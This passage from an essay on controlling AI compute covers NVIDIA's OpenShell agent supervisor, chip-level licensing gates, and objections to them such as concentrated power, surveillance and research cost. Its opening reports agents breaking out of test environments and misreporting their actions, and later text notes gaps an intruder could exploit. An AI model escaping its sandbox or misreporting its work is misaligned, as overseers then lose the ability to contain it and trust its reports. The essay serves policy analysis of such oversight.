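NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, the network-card system that checks agents' requests, is further along, since customers can already use part of it. NVIDIA introduced it after several laboratories had reported agents breaking out of test environments and, in some cases, misreporting what they had done. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the software, OpenShell, was broadly available as open source at the September launch. The hardware layer, Sentry, is optional. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform. On 1 December, NVIDIA named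 IBM, Databricks and Palantir among the companies that had adopted OpenShell.

OpenShell applies the logic of an admitted set to an agent's requests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes a supervisor outside the agent's sandbox that denies access by default and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and inserts them only after a request has passed. A "policy prover" checks whether the permissions stay within the operator's limits and, if they don't, finds an action that exceeds them. These controls might have prevented the takeover by the intruder in the training cluster. They wouldn't stop approved training kernels from running afterwards, because OpenShell doesn't inspect kernels.

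### Objections to hardware control of computing

Many people think that whoever buys a computer should decide what it runs. A gate enforced against the owner takes that decision away, and the buyer can't undo it. Supporters reply that the gate would affect only a tiny class of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and they want controls to apply only to the largest developers.

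That is a good answer as long as the class stays small. But O'Gara and colleagues also list as an advantage that the mechanisms could help chip companies enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who buy Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips in bulk to train AI. A tool for preventing catastrophes would then protect a manufacturer's prices, which is the kind of expansion that critics of owner control fear. A legal limit on what the gate may enforce seems necessary, because the hardware will enforce any rule with a valid signature. The objection does not apply when a laboratory installs a gate to protect its own cluster and keeps the keys.

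**Concentrated power** is a more serious worry. Whoever signs the licences can switch off other people's computing, and if the licences expire, they can do it by not signing new ones. Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source and free of hidden means of surveillance or control, with outsiders able to verify that it works as described. Requiring approval from several parties prevents one government from changing the rules alone, but it doesn't prevent a shutdown, because the minority that can block an update could also refuse to sign licences. Longer licences reduce this risk, but they also give a cheating owner more time.

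O'Gara and colleagues point out that advanced AI could itself concentrate power in a few hands, so leaving computing uncontrolled carries a similar risk. Whether a gate raises or lowers that risk depends mostly on who holds the signing keys. If all the signers answered to the same government, the gate would be hard to defend as a safeguard against concentrated power, however well it worked.

The risk of surveillance depends partly on a gate's design. O'Gara and colleagues accept that carelessly designed mechanisms could let governments spy on people and suppress legitimate activity, and that companies would worry about trade secrets. A gate has an advantage over remote monitoring because it can inspect a job on the chip and send nothing out. An operation counter needs to reveal only one number. Even so, a regulator who issues licences learns how many chips each owner has and roughly how heavily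 they are used, and a pattern of requests could reveal that a company has begun a large training run.

The burden would fall most heavily on researchers, especially those who study dangerous behaviour and need to alter models in ways an approver might not like. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong support from leadership. These figures cover hardware costs but not the time spent waiting for approval.

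Exempting small amounts of computation would spare most researchers. Eight H100s running for a month perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶, so a rule could exempt groups of that size and still cover the largest runs. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related option, limiting how many accelerators can connect at high speed, which would leave smaller-scale training unaffected. However, an intruder who only wants to strip the safeguards from an existing model could also use the exemption, and any threshold high enough to leave academic research alone is too high to prevent that.

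The most practical objection to a gate is that many chips without one already exist. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because developers may still be using data centres from 2025–2030 long afterwards. That date now looks out of reach for anything built into the chip. Each year of delay adds more accelerators that will run any program, and a country with its own chip industry, such as China, can keep making them.

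How many machines need gates depends on the purpose. A laboratory that wants to stop intruders needs them only on its own machines. An agreement between states needs gates, or inspectors, on nearly all the large clusters, and it has to give owners some reason to accept them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators might allow sales to countries that would otherwise face export controls if they could be confident about what a chip is doing. They add that this confidence might have to be extremely high before any government relaxed its existing controls.
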